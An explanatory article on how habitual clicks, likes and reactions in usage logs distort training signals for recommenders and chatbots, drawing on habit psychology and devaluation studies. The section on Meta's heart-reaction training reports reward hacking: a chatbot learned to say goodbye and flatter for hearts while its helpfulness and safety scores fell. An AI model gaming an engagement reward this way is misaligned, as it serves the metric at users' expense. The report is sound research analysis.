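# Telling habitual from goal-directed user behavior in engagement data used to train AI

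## Habits, goals and what a usage log records

Many AI systems learn partly from engagement data, which are records of what users do with a product, such as clicks, viewing time, posts, reactions and return visits. Recommenders, which choose or rank the items a user sees, depend heavily on these records, and chatbot developers use them too. Some of the recorded behavior is goal-directed, meaning that the user acts to get a result they want, and some is habit, which a familiar cue triggers whether or not the user wants the result at that moment. Psychologists have studied this difference in rats and people for decades, but a log of app use seldom shows it.

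Two invented people, Ines and Karl, open the same transit app at 8 a.m. every day. Ines wants to know whether her train is late, because if it is she will take the bus. Karl used to catch the same train but now cycles to work. He opens the app because it is eight o'clock and he is standing in the kitchen with his phone in his hand. Each looks at the departures screen for twelve seconds and closes the app. The company's server stores a user number, a time, a screen and a duration for each visit, so the two rows differ only in the user number, and the same would be true of a year of rows.

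A summer closure of the line could reveal the difference between the two, because Ines would stop checking and Karl might well carry on. Psychologists use the same idea in outcome devaluation experiments, where they make the result of a learned action worthless and see whether the action continues.

### Goal-directed and habitual responses

Ines's tap is goal-directed because it depends on her belief that opening the app will bring up the departure times and on her current desire to know them. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) state these requirements in a testable form. A goal-directed action changes when its causal link to its consequences changes, or when the value of those consequences changes. Ines would stop opening the app if it began to show yesterday's times, and she has no reason to open it on a day when she works from home.

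Karl's tap can happen without the belief or the desire. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a habit as an association in memory between a context and a response. Perceiving the context brings the response to mind directly, and people tend to carry it out. The cue can be a place, a time of day or the previous action in a sequence. For social media, *Habits and the electronic herd* (Anderson and Wood, 2020) adds page layouts, message alerts, the smartphone itself, a bus ride and boredom. These cues don't force people to act. In an example that Wood and colleagues borrow, a professor knows that the doorway he has used for years is closed for renovation, but walks to it anyway, then turns toward another one.

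A habit can also serve a goal without depending on it. Drivers who fasten their seatbelts out of habit are safer for it, even if they don't think about safety each time. So habitual behavior is not necessarily unwanted. If Karl went back to taking the train, the same automatic tap would be useful to him again.

Karl presumably began where Ines is now, checking the app because he wanted the answer. The answer came at once, and he kept checking in the same kitchen at the same hour. Each rewarded repetition in a stable setting strengthens the link between setting and response a little. Anderson and Wood point out that the brain's release of dopamine, which helps to form the link, has effects lasting a few seconds at most, so a benefit that arrives much later does little to build a habit. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* compares people who repeated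 a behavior in a stable context with people whose context varied, and its results support the role of the setting.

As a habit grows stronger, intentions have less influence on behavior. In a 2007 study of television news that Anderson and Wood describe, Ji and Wood measured students' viewing habits and their intentions for the coming week, then collected daily reports of their viewing. Students with weak habits watched as much or as little as they had intended. Students with a strong habit of watching in a particular place watched a fairly constant amount regardless of their intentions.

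How long the change takes is much less certain. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits such as flossing, stretching and drinking water, and rated 11 of them as having a high risk of bias. Two of the studies gave median times of 59 and 66 days, with individual times ranging from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the habit threshold. These figures may not apply to phone use, since opening an app takes less effort than flossing and happens more often. Habits also strengthen gradually, and Wood and colleagues note that no clear line divides weak ones from strong ones, so any cutoff a company chose, such as the fiftieth opening, would be arbitrary.

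Some psychologists reject the division between habitual and goal-directed behavior. Kruglanski and Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive all human action. On their account, the professor at the closed door was still pursuing a leftover goal of using it, and Karl would have some goal too, perhaps to fill an idle moment. Wood and colleagues reply that nobody could ever refute this, because a defender can always propose another goal when one is ruled out. They also cite an experiment in which hungry participants, after long training to choose carrots, kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms, regardless of their implicit attitudes to either food. Wood and colleagues' case seems stronger, but the dispute matters less for anyone reading a log. Even if Karl's tap serves some hidden goal, that goal is not to learn when the train leaves, which is what an engineer would infer from the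 log.

The opposite mistake is to call an action a habit merely because it fails the tests for goal-directed action. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that a person who is confused or forgetful, or who has trouble connecting beliefs about an outcome with a desire for it, will also fail these tests. For example, a commuter who has not heard that the line is closed will keep checking the app, but this does not show that the checking is a habit.

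### Automaticity

Habits are automatic, and researchers often measure them by their automaticity, the degree to which an action runs quickly and with little thought. Singh and colleagues cite the psychologist John Bargh's list of its features: lack of awareness, efficiency, uncontrollability and lack of intention. An automatic action may show all of these or only some. A flinch at a loud noise is automatic but isn't a habit, because it doesn't take practice. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* rejects as too simple the view that habits are automatic and goal-directed actions are not. It proposes asking what the action varies with. If Tom drinks a beer after work to get drunk, his action is goal-directed, and he would accept any other drink that had the same effect. A habitual action varies more with the setting than with the outcome.

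Logs contain no measure of automaticity, and frequency is only a rough substitute. In Anderson and Wood's surveys, how often people had posted correlated with how automatic posting felt to them at 0.46 on Twitter and 0.50 on Facebook, so frequency accounted for at most a quarter of the variation. *Zooming in on Smartphone Habits* combined detailed phone logs from 889 German internet users with short surveys during the day, and found that duration of use predicted felt automaticity more consistently than frequency did. Longer sessions were associated with felt automaticity, but glances, which many people would name as the typical phone habit, were not. Both projects relied on self-reports, which is a problem if lack of awareness is part of what makes an action automatic.

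### What else leaves the same record

Karl's row in the log would look the same if he had a stable preference for the app. If he enjoyed following the railway and valued the departures screen for its own sake, he would return just as regularly, but he would do so for a reason and would change his behavior if that reason went away. Anderson and Wood summarize an experiment by Itzchakov and colleagues that distinguishes the two cases. Participants read a message that convinced them of the health risks of sugar, then chose a drink for a taste test. Those without a habit of drinking sugared beverages acted on their new opinion, but those with the habit still chose the sugared drink, even though the message had persuaded them too.

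Someone who sees a thumbnail and suddenly wants to watch the video has a momentary impulse, which differs from a habit because a habit can run without any wanting. *The Addict in Us all* makes this distinction between habits and "incentive salience desires", which are cravings that a tempting cue can trigger. Either can influence a person without the other, though they often occur together. In a log, an impulse that returns every evening is hard to tell from an evening habit.

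Many users would call their own behavior addiction. The word normally refers to a cluster of symptoms that includes difficulty controlling use, craving, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. In 2025 Anderson and Wood published a survey of 380 US Instagram users, a roughly representative sample with an average age of 44. According to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, which carries the publisher's release, 18% of them at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% showed symptoms indicating a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that people picked up the word from the press. They counted 4,383 US news articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, the users they prompted to think of their use as an addiction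 reported less control over it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

The survey gives good reason not to interpret heavy use as addiction. It is weaker evidence that habit explains the rest, because a person without symptoms of addiction may simply like Instagram. Its sample, with an average age of 44, is also weak evidence about teenagers. Psychologists quoted in The Independent's *Instagram users are scrolling out of habit not addiction, study finds* had other objections. Audrey Tang observed that people who see constant checking as normal are less likely to notice that it impairs them, which would lower the count of symptoms. David Harley argued that habits can also do harm, and that companies condition these habits through the design of their products. *Studying problems, not problematic usage* (Meier, 2022) proposes studying technology habits directly instead of counting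 screen time or using the addiction approach, which defines the usage as a problem from the start.

Finally, a default can produce a log entry without any response from the user, even a habitual one. With autoplay, the next video starts unless someone stops it, and an endless feed has no last page where the user would decide whether to continue. Anderson and Wood report that Facebook had added autoplay to all videos on the site by December 2013. The resulting viewing time may reflect interest, habit, or a video left playing while the user does something else.

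### The inversion problem

These distinctions matter for AI because engineers use the log to compute a training signal, a quantity that they adjust the system to predict or increase. For a social media feed, this is commonly the chance that a user will interact with a post. The system predicts that chance from the posts the user has liked or clicked before, and puts the likeliest posts at the top. Chatbot developers often first train a reward model on people's ratings or reactions so that it can score the chatbot's answers, then use those scores as the chatbot's training signal. In both cases, developers use a record of behavior in place of a judgment about what people want.

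*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) uses an imaginary "smart pantry" to show how this goes wrong. The pantry observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. It always restocks the milk, and it occasionally orders something new that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, which he had kept in check by having only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos disappear quickly, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders even more. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

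The pantry's maker in this story has no motive to push snacks, because it earns money only if customers stay happy enough to buy another pantry or recommend it to friends. The failure comes from the data, which record what the owner ate but not what he wanted to eat. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the term "inversion problem" for any task where the goal involves a mental state but the data contain only behavior, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behavior. They compare it to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires physics, which relates the speed of sound in water to temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring wishes from engagement data would similarly require a theory of how wishes turn into clicks.

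More data will not separate habit from goal. After a year of mornings, a predictor could forecast Karl's and Ines's eight o'clock taps with the same near-perfect accuracy, but that would not show that only one of them cares about trains. The inversion problem arises only when a company wants to satisfy its users rather than just get more taps.

The Doritos are closer to impulse than to habit, since the owner wants them when they are in front of him. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the argument to choices that people make almost automatically, but add that automatic responses usually serve people well, especially in predictable settings where they have had plenty of practice. Removing every habitual click would therefore remove many that match what the user would have chosen on reflection.

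### Opening the app and what follows

Real sessions are longer than the single tap used as an example so far, and the label "habit" rarely fits a whole session. Anderson and Wood stress that using social media consists of many behaviors (logging on, scrolling, clicking, reading, reacting, posting), each of which can become habitual to its own degree. Someone may log on and start typing automatically while thinking hard about what to post. Research on exercise has terms for part of this. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits* distinguishes an instigation habit, in which a cue starts one of several possible behaviors, from an execution habit, in which cues trigger the smaller steps within a behavior.

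Suppose Karl opens the app for no reason and sees a notice that the line will close on Sunday, when he had planned to visit his sister. He reads it for two minutes and looks up a bus. Only opening the app was habitual. A system that labeled the whole session a habit and gave it less weight would lose the only useful evidence of what he wanted.

A person may also open an app on purpose and then slip into habit inside it. Anderson and Wood describe a 2015 study by Vishwanath in which college students received a friend request from a fake Facebook profile. Habitual users often accepted it, seemingly without thought, and two weeks later they were also likely to give the same profile personal information. Even those highly concerned about privacy did so. The log of such a session contains an accepted request, which a recommender would ordinarily treat as evidence that the user wants more contacts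 of that kind. Some models of user behavior allow for this mixture by dividing control within a session between a fast, impulsive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, though System 1 covers much more than habit.

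## How habitual responses become a training signal

When a user responds out of habit, the server records the event and a program turns the record into a label. Engineers fit a model to millions of these labels, and the product then shows or writes more of whatever the model scores highly.

### From a like to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow much of this path. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X describes a system that gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, then ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

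Suppose Ines and Karl both follow a photographer of old railway stations. Ines taps the heart on a picture of a flooded platform because she wants to see more like it. While waiting for his lunch, Karl taps the heart on nearly everything the photographer posts, and afterwards he couldn't say what was in the pictures. The server records each tap as a user, a post, an action and a time. To train a ranker, a program turns each tap into an example labeled 1, meaning the user liked the post.

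The ranker's inputs come from the user's history. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists likes, replies, time spent and profile visits, as well as blocks and mutes. From these the model estimates the chance of 15 different reactions to each new post. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, they range from likes, replies and viewing time to mutes, blocks and reports. X multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

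score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p is the predicted chance of a reaction and w is the weight X gives that reaction. A high score moves a post up the feed.

At the first step, the server records Karl's like but not the reason for it. The log also contains a few clues, such as the hour, the speed of the tap and the fact that he likes almost everything from this account. The labeling step then gives his like the same value as Ines's. Even if the model still receives the clues as inputs, they only help it predict Karl's next tap.

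Habitual likes can reverse the order of posts in a feed. Suppose Karl likes nine of every ten posts by the photographer, but eight of those nine likes are out of habit. He likes four of every ten posts by a railway historian, always because he enjoyed the post. A well-fitted model predicts a 0.9 chance that he will like the photographer's next post and a 0.4 chance for the historian's, so the feed puts the photographer's post first. If only the likes Karl gave because he enjoyed the post were counted, the chances would be 0.1 and 0.4, and the historian's post would come first.

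In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that recommenders favor unreflective behavior in general. In this account, fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict because they are more frequent than considered ones and more consistent across people. Systems that optimize for predicted behavior therefore end up promoting the content that triggers these reactions. Habits fit this argument well because they recur in the same settings. But Lerman offers a framework without new data, and predictability alone doesn't raise a post's ranking. If a model is almost certain that a user will ignore a post, it will rank that post lower.

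### Hearts as a reward for a chatbot

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing among existing posts, so its developers need a way to turn predicted reactions into changes in how it writes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot.

To leave a heart, a user presses and holds on a reply and then selects the symbol. People do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They added extra examples with hearts until 10% of the data had one. Their reward model was a fairly small language model trained on this data to estimate the chance of a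 heart.

Both labels are crude. A 1 may reflect gratitude, politeness or habit, and every reply that a user loved but didn't mark still counts as a 0.

To train the chatbot itself, the team had it write four replies to each prompt and updated it using the best-scoring one. They also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and a penalty that kept the chatbot close to its starting point. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and compared weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

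Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the small weight received 9.7% more hearts than the one with none. The version with the large weight received 28% more, an increase from about 100 hearts to 128 per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, although one person may send many prompts and leave many hearts.

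The side effects grew with the weight on hearts. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

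Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. Some users may have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, and others may have answered a goodbye with a heart out of habit. In the training data, every heart counted in favor of the last message, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye.

In the detailed results, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one, and the safety score fell in both versions, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The reward model for hearts also sometimes marked down justified refusals, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second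 week, which is a reasonable commercial test, but users can also come back out of habit.

### Why another Meta team kept reactions out of direct training

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, were more cautious about such signals. While developing 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, they trained predictors for five user behaviors: sending another message within ten minutes, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. They found that only the predictors for sending another message and giving a thumbs-up were consistently reliable, and in the end they used these two only to select training data.

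For this selection, a model writes several replies to a prompt from real traffic, the reward models rank them, and the best reply goes into the training set if its score is high enough. The main score comes from a preference model that the team trained on annotators' comparisons of replies, and the user-behavior predictors add to it. A flaw in a predictor can do only limited damage because it affects the choice among a few replies that existing models would have written anyway. But reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the chatbot to raise the score, so even a small flaw can eventually make it say "bye" habitually.

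Nie and colleagues give several reasons for not optimizing the signals directly. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a predictor learns to prefer long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, which matches what Han and colleagues saw with hearts. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can do well by recognizing the topic without judging the reply. A user's mood from earlier turns also affects the score of the latest one.

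They also cite the failure of their twelfth version. On user traffic, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range of 50 to 65%, but on internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the chatbot had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. This failure is evidence about optimizing too hard for any learned reward, rather than about thumbs-ups in particular.

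"Reliable" here means only that, in a small study, the two predictors mostly agreed with the preference model, whose annotators had judged which replies were more engaging. This doesn't show that continuing a conversation reflects what the user wants. Someone may send another message because they are absorbed, because the reply was wrong, or because they chat with the same character every night. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to learn from the feedback in users' follow-up messages, including what the user had wanted, such as a clarification. This improved a model's results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

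Habit can still affect the process even when the use of these signals is limited. Nie and colleagues judge each new version in a seven-day live test, partly by how regularly people engage with it. Someone who uses it every night out of habit raises that figure as much as someone who uses it every night out of interest.

### A laboratory test with rushed choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) indirectly measured how much thought went into a reaction, which neither Meta team did. It studied people's tendency to favor members of their own group, which psychologists have found to be stronger in snap decisions than in slow ones. A ranker that learns from snap decisions should therefore show more of this bias.

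Their model gives the chance that a user clicks on a post as

Pr(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

where u is the post's value to the user, g is 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 if not, and b is the strength of the bias, which is greater when people choose quickly. For a post with u = 1, the chance of a click is 73% if the author is from the user's own group. With b = 0.3, it is 67% for an equally valuable post by someone from another group. A ranker that sorts by predicted clicks will put the first post above the second every time, so a gap of six percentage points becomes a fixed order.

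To test this, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list of 42, shown three at a time. Each movie came with a real review under a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. A reviewer counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race or gender. About half the participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The rushed group did choose faster, taking 3.8 minutes on average compared with 5.7 for the others. A second experiment repeated the task with 753 white men.

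The team then trained separate rankers on the rushed and unhurried choices and tested them on the same held-out participants. The table shows how much more often people chose movies reviewed by members of their own group, and how many places higher the rankers ranked those movies.

| Experiment and condition | Advantage in people's choices | Advantage in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, unhurried | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
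| First, rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| Second, unhurried | 0.8 percentage points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Second, rushed | 0.5 percentage points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory well. Rushed people favored their own group more, and the ranker trained on their choices showed more of the same bias. The second is harder to interpret. Rushing made no detectable difference to the men's choices, yet the ranker trained on the rushed choices was more biased. Agan and colleagues explain that a ranker averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But that doesn't explain why the ranker was more biased in the rushed condition, where the choices were less biased. Each condition produced only one ranker, trained on a few hundred people's choices, so chance may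 explain some of the difference.

### The Facebook audits

Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts and learns from reactions that people give quickly and in large numbers. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose less often and more carefully.

To check that difference, they surveyed 300 people about how they decide whether to react to a post and whether to add a suggested friend. The questions covered mental effort, gut feeling, careful consideration, how easily people could explain the decision, and how many seconds it took. People reported more deliberation about adding friends on all nine measures. The gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, and a simple average of the measures differed by 0.22. This suggests that reacting to posts is slightly more automatic than adding friends.

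For the US audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens over Zoom and rated posts from people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An assistant noted each poster's apparent race. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher than other posts that users wanted to see equally. Posts rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.69 places higher. The ratings showed no significant preference for own-group posts. Users might have hidden such a preference, but none of the 50 participants asked about the study's purpose mentioned race.

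A subset of 436 users also went through their first 60 friend suggestions. The audit detected no advantage for the user's own group in these suggestions, and its margin of error excluded any advantage larger than about 0.19 places.

Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups. News Feed again favored the user's own group, by 1.11 places. The estimate for friend suggestions was only about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places. The Indian audit is therefore a useful replication for News Feed but adds little on friend suggestions.

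### What the comparison can support

The two algorithms differ in more than how automatic the behavior in their data is. News Feed ranks posts from people the user mostly knows already, and has a stream of fresh reactions to learn from. People You May Know ranks people, and may depend more on mutual friends and less on past choices. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see how either algorithm works. Any of these differences could bias one algorithm but not the other, and comparing just two algorithms can't show which difference is responsible.

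The audits also adjusted for different ratings. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar they were with each suggested friend. If people know more members of their own group, adjusting for familiarity could hide a bias. That doesn't seem to have happened in the US, where suggested friends from the user's own group and from other groups had almost the same average position, 30.4 and 30.3, before any adjustment. In News Feed, Facebook might promote posts by relatives, who tend to share the user's race. But in a smaller group of users who said how they knew each person, the bias remained among posts by people outside the family.

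Even if automaticity explains the difference, the automatic responses may not be habits. Participants in the movie experiment were in a hurry, but the experiment was a single session with unfamiliar reviewers, so they had no chance to form a habit of choosing those movies. *Powerful Instructions* reviews evidence that a task can become automatic as soon as someone receives the instructions, without practice. *Two facets of automaticity* reports that, across five datasets with 1,065 participants in total, people whose movements were more automatic showed less habitual control over which action they took. The Facebook survey doesn't establish habit either, because it asked about effort and speed but not about repetition, familiar cues, or whether people would keep reacting if they no longer cared about the result.

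Some of the reactions that shape News Feed are probably habitual, since about half of the audited users said they used Facebook daily. But the study supports the broader claim that a ranker can learn tendencies that people show when they respond without much thought but don't endorse when asked.

Agan and colleagues suggest two ways of correcting for this. A company could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, train a model to predict where clicks and ratings disagree, and adjust the ranking accordingly. Or it could compare a more automatic behavior with a less automatic one. They cite a New York Times report that TikTok's formula combined predicted likes, comments and playing time, and letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment. The second method needs no ratings, but commenting is also more public and takes more effort than watching, so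 videos that a shy viewer loves but doesn't comment on would look like automatic choices.

### When the system supplies the cues

A ranker's output also affects its future data. Lerman describes a loop in which data on people's behavior trains the algorithm, the algorithm decides what they see, and what they see shapes their behavior. One of Lerman's examples is MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few came to dominate, and which songs became popular varied widely between otherwise identical groups. A song's quality, measured in a group without such rankings, was a poor guide to its success.

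Agan and colleagues tested one turn of the loop by using the ranker they had trained on rushed choices to order movies for a new sample of white men, while others saw a random order. With the random order, participants chose own-group recommendations 0.9 percentage points more often than other recommendations, which was not a significant difference. With the ranker's order, the gap was 3.6 points, presumably because people tend to start at the top. However, these participants also read that the order reflected "what we think you'd like most", which may have given them another reason to choose from the top.

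Habits could make the loop stronger, because a platform controls much of the setting in which they form, including the layout, the order of posts and the timing of alerts. Suppose a model predicts that Karl will open alerts about the station photographer at lunchtime, and the platform starts to send more of them at that hour. Karl sees the cue more often and taps more often, which strengthens his habit. The extra alerts have helped make the prediction correct, and the next batch of training data shows an even higher chance that he will tap.

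This account combines psychologists' knowledge of habit formation with engineers' knowledge of rankers. Neither Lerman nor Agan and colleagues measured whether a user's habits grew stronger as a system retrained on them.

Chatbot developers sometimes deliberately train on conversations with their latest model. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts from older ones. But those conversations also contain the chatbot's own earlier replies, which it tends to imitate. Even when the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so that they could not affect the score, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

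## The outcome devaluation test and its record in people

An outcome devaluation test could help show whether Karl's tap on the transit app is a habit. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats in the early 1980s, and it became the standard way to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. It has worked much less well in people, for reasons that also limit what anyone can learn from a usage log.

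### Training, devaluing and testing

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill in its home cage or by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and counts the presses.

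The devaluation happens away from the lever so that the rat never experiences a press followed by a bad pellet. If the rat then presses less, it must have combined the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are no longer worth having, so the pressing is goal-directed. Habitual pressing depends only on a link between the lever and the press, and devaluing the pellets in the home cage doesn't change that link.

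The lever has to deliver nothing during the test because the rat could otherwise learn something new. If the pellets kept coming, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would get food that disgusts it after each press, so the habit would weaken and the rat would soon press less. A goal-directed rat would also press less, so the experimenter couldn't tell the two apart.

Products in everyday use rarely meet this condition. If the transit app began to show only an error message, Karl would eventually stop opening it even if his tap were a pure habit, because repeatedly seeing the error would produce new learning.

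Animals and people gradually stop responding when the pellets or other rewards stop coming, so experimenters keep the test short and compare the devalued action with a similar one whose outcome is still worth having. Discouragement or fatigue could reduce both actions, but a larger drop in the devalued one shows sensitivity to the outcome.

As Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) recount in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that rats with moderate training press less for a devalued food, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Their behavior has become outcome-insensitive, meaning it does not change when the value of its result changes. Many later animal experiments repeated the finding.

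### A devaluation index

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a current version of the test. Their mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days of practice on the final reward schedule and the other had seven. Each mouse then took two ten-minute tests without rewards. Before one test it could drink as much as it liked of the flavor it had worked for, and before the other test it could drink the flavor it had not worked for. Because the mouse drank before both tests, general fullness could not explain a difference between them.

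To compare energetic mice with sluggish ones, the team calculated an index:

devaluation index = devalued presses / (devalued presses + valued presses)

Suppose a mouse presses 20 times after filling up on its own flavor and 60 times after filling up on the other. Its index is 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25. A mouse that presses 45 times in both tests has an index of 45 / 90 = 0.5, which means devaluation made no difference.

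Among 27 mice, those with little practice pressed much less for the devalued flavor, while those with more practice pressed about equally whether or not the flavor was devalued. In a separate test, each press delayed a drink that would otherwise have arrived by itself. The mice with more practice pressed more and so got fewer drinks.

The team also used a drug-controlled receptor to quiet the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. This made the highly practiced mice sensitive to devaluation again. They evidently still knew what reward the lever delivered and what that reward was worth, so their earlier persistence can't have come from forgetting either. Experiments with people rarely include such a strong check.

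### One day of practice against three

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) was the first paper to report the same effect of practice in people. Volunteers who had fasted for at least six hours lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips, which they would eat later. An abstract pattern on the screen showed which snack was available. People could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average.

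One group practiced for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it almost as much as for the other.

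This looked like Adams's result, but the groups were small, with 16 people who practiced for one day and 15 who practiced for three. Those counts leave out one outlier, whom Tricomi and colleagues excluded, but including that person would not have changed the conclusions.

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect. In the first two experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid something unpleasant, in the third they earned points, and the last two closely copied the snack experiment.

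| Task | People | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding mild shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | The experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Earning coins under time pressure | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | After a "stock market crash", some coins cost points |
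| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

Extra practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, responses to the cue for the disconnected side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the side that was still connected, and the amount of practice made no clear difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, with a p-value of 0.062, but the pattern did not fit habit formation, because the people with the most practice were, if anything, more sensitive than those with a moderate amount.

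Small samples are unlikely to explain these failures. Tricomi and colleagues' effect was so large that 16 people would have given an 80% chance of detecting it again, and both snack experiments had far more. The scanner may have mattered, because it is noisy and possibly stressful. De Wit and colleagues also found that the instructions differed. Participants in the original study were told only on their first day that they needn't keep pressing for food they no longer wanted. The one-day group heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group heard it two days before. The original groups may therefore have differed in how well they remembered the instructions rather than in how strong their habits were. In the two repeats, everyone heard the instructions every day.

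Persistence is also ambiguous, because people with weak goal-directed control can fail the test without having a strong habit. De Wit and colleagues cite research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients often keep responding for devalued outcomes. In one study, the patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome. If strong habits were responsible, the failures should have been associated with how well patients knew which response belonged to which cue, but they were not.

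In another classic test, the reward arrives regardless of what the person does, so responding no longer helps. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used this test and also found no sign of habits after three days of training. One possible reason is that a few days in a laboratory are too short and too unlike daily life. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) give this as a reason to move the experiment to people's own phones.

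### Did habits form within a day?

To settle the conflict over the snack experiment, four laboratories in the United States, Germany, Australia and Israel repeated it with more than 300 people. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports the five resulting data sets. People reduced their pressing more for the devalued snack than for the other one in all five, and three days of training did not produce a significantly different result from one day in any of them.

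Pool and colleagues then looked at individuals, using an index that takes account of how fast each person pressed during training:

adaptation index = change in pressing for the valued snack − change in pressing for the devalued snack

Suppose someone presses twice a second for each snack in training. In the test they press 1.9 times a second for the valued snack and 0.7 times for the devalued one. The changes are −0.1 and −1.3, so the index is −0.1 − (−1.3) = 1.2. Someone who keeps pressing twice a second for each snack has an index of 0.

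The team's statistical model of these scores divided the 306 people into a cluster of 94 who had clearly adapted to the devaluation and a cluster of 212 who had adapted little or not at all. The larger cluster contained 68% of the people trained for one day and 71% of those trained for three.

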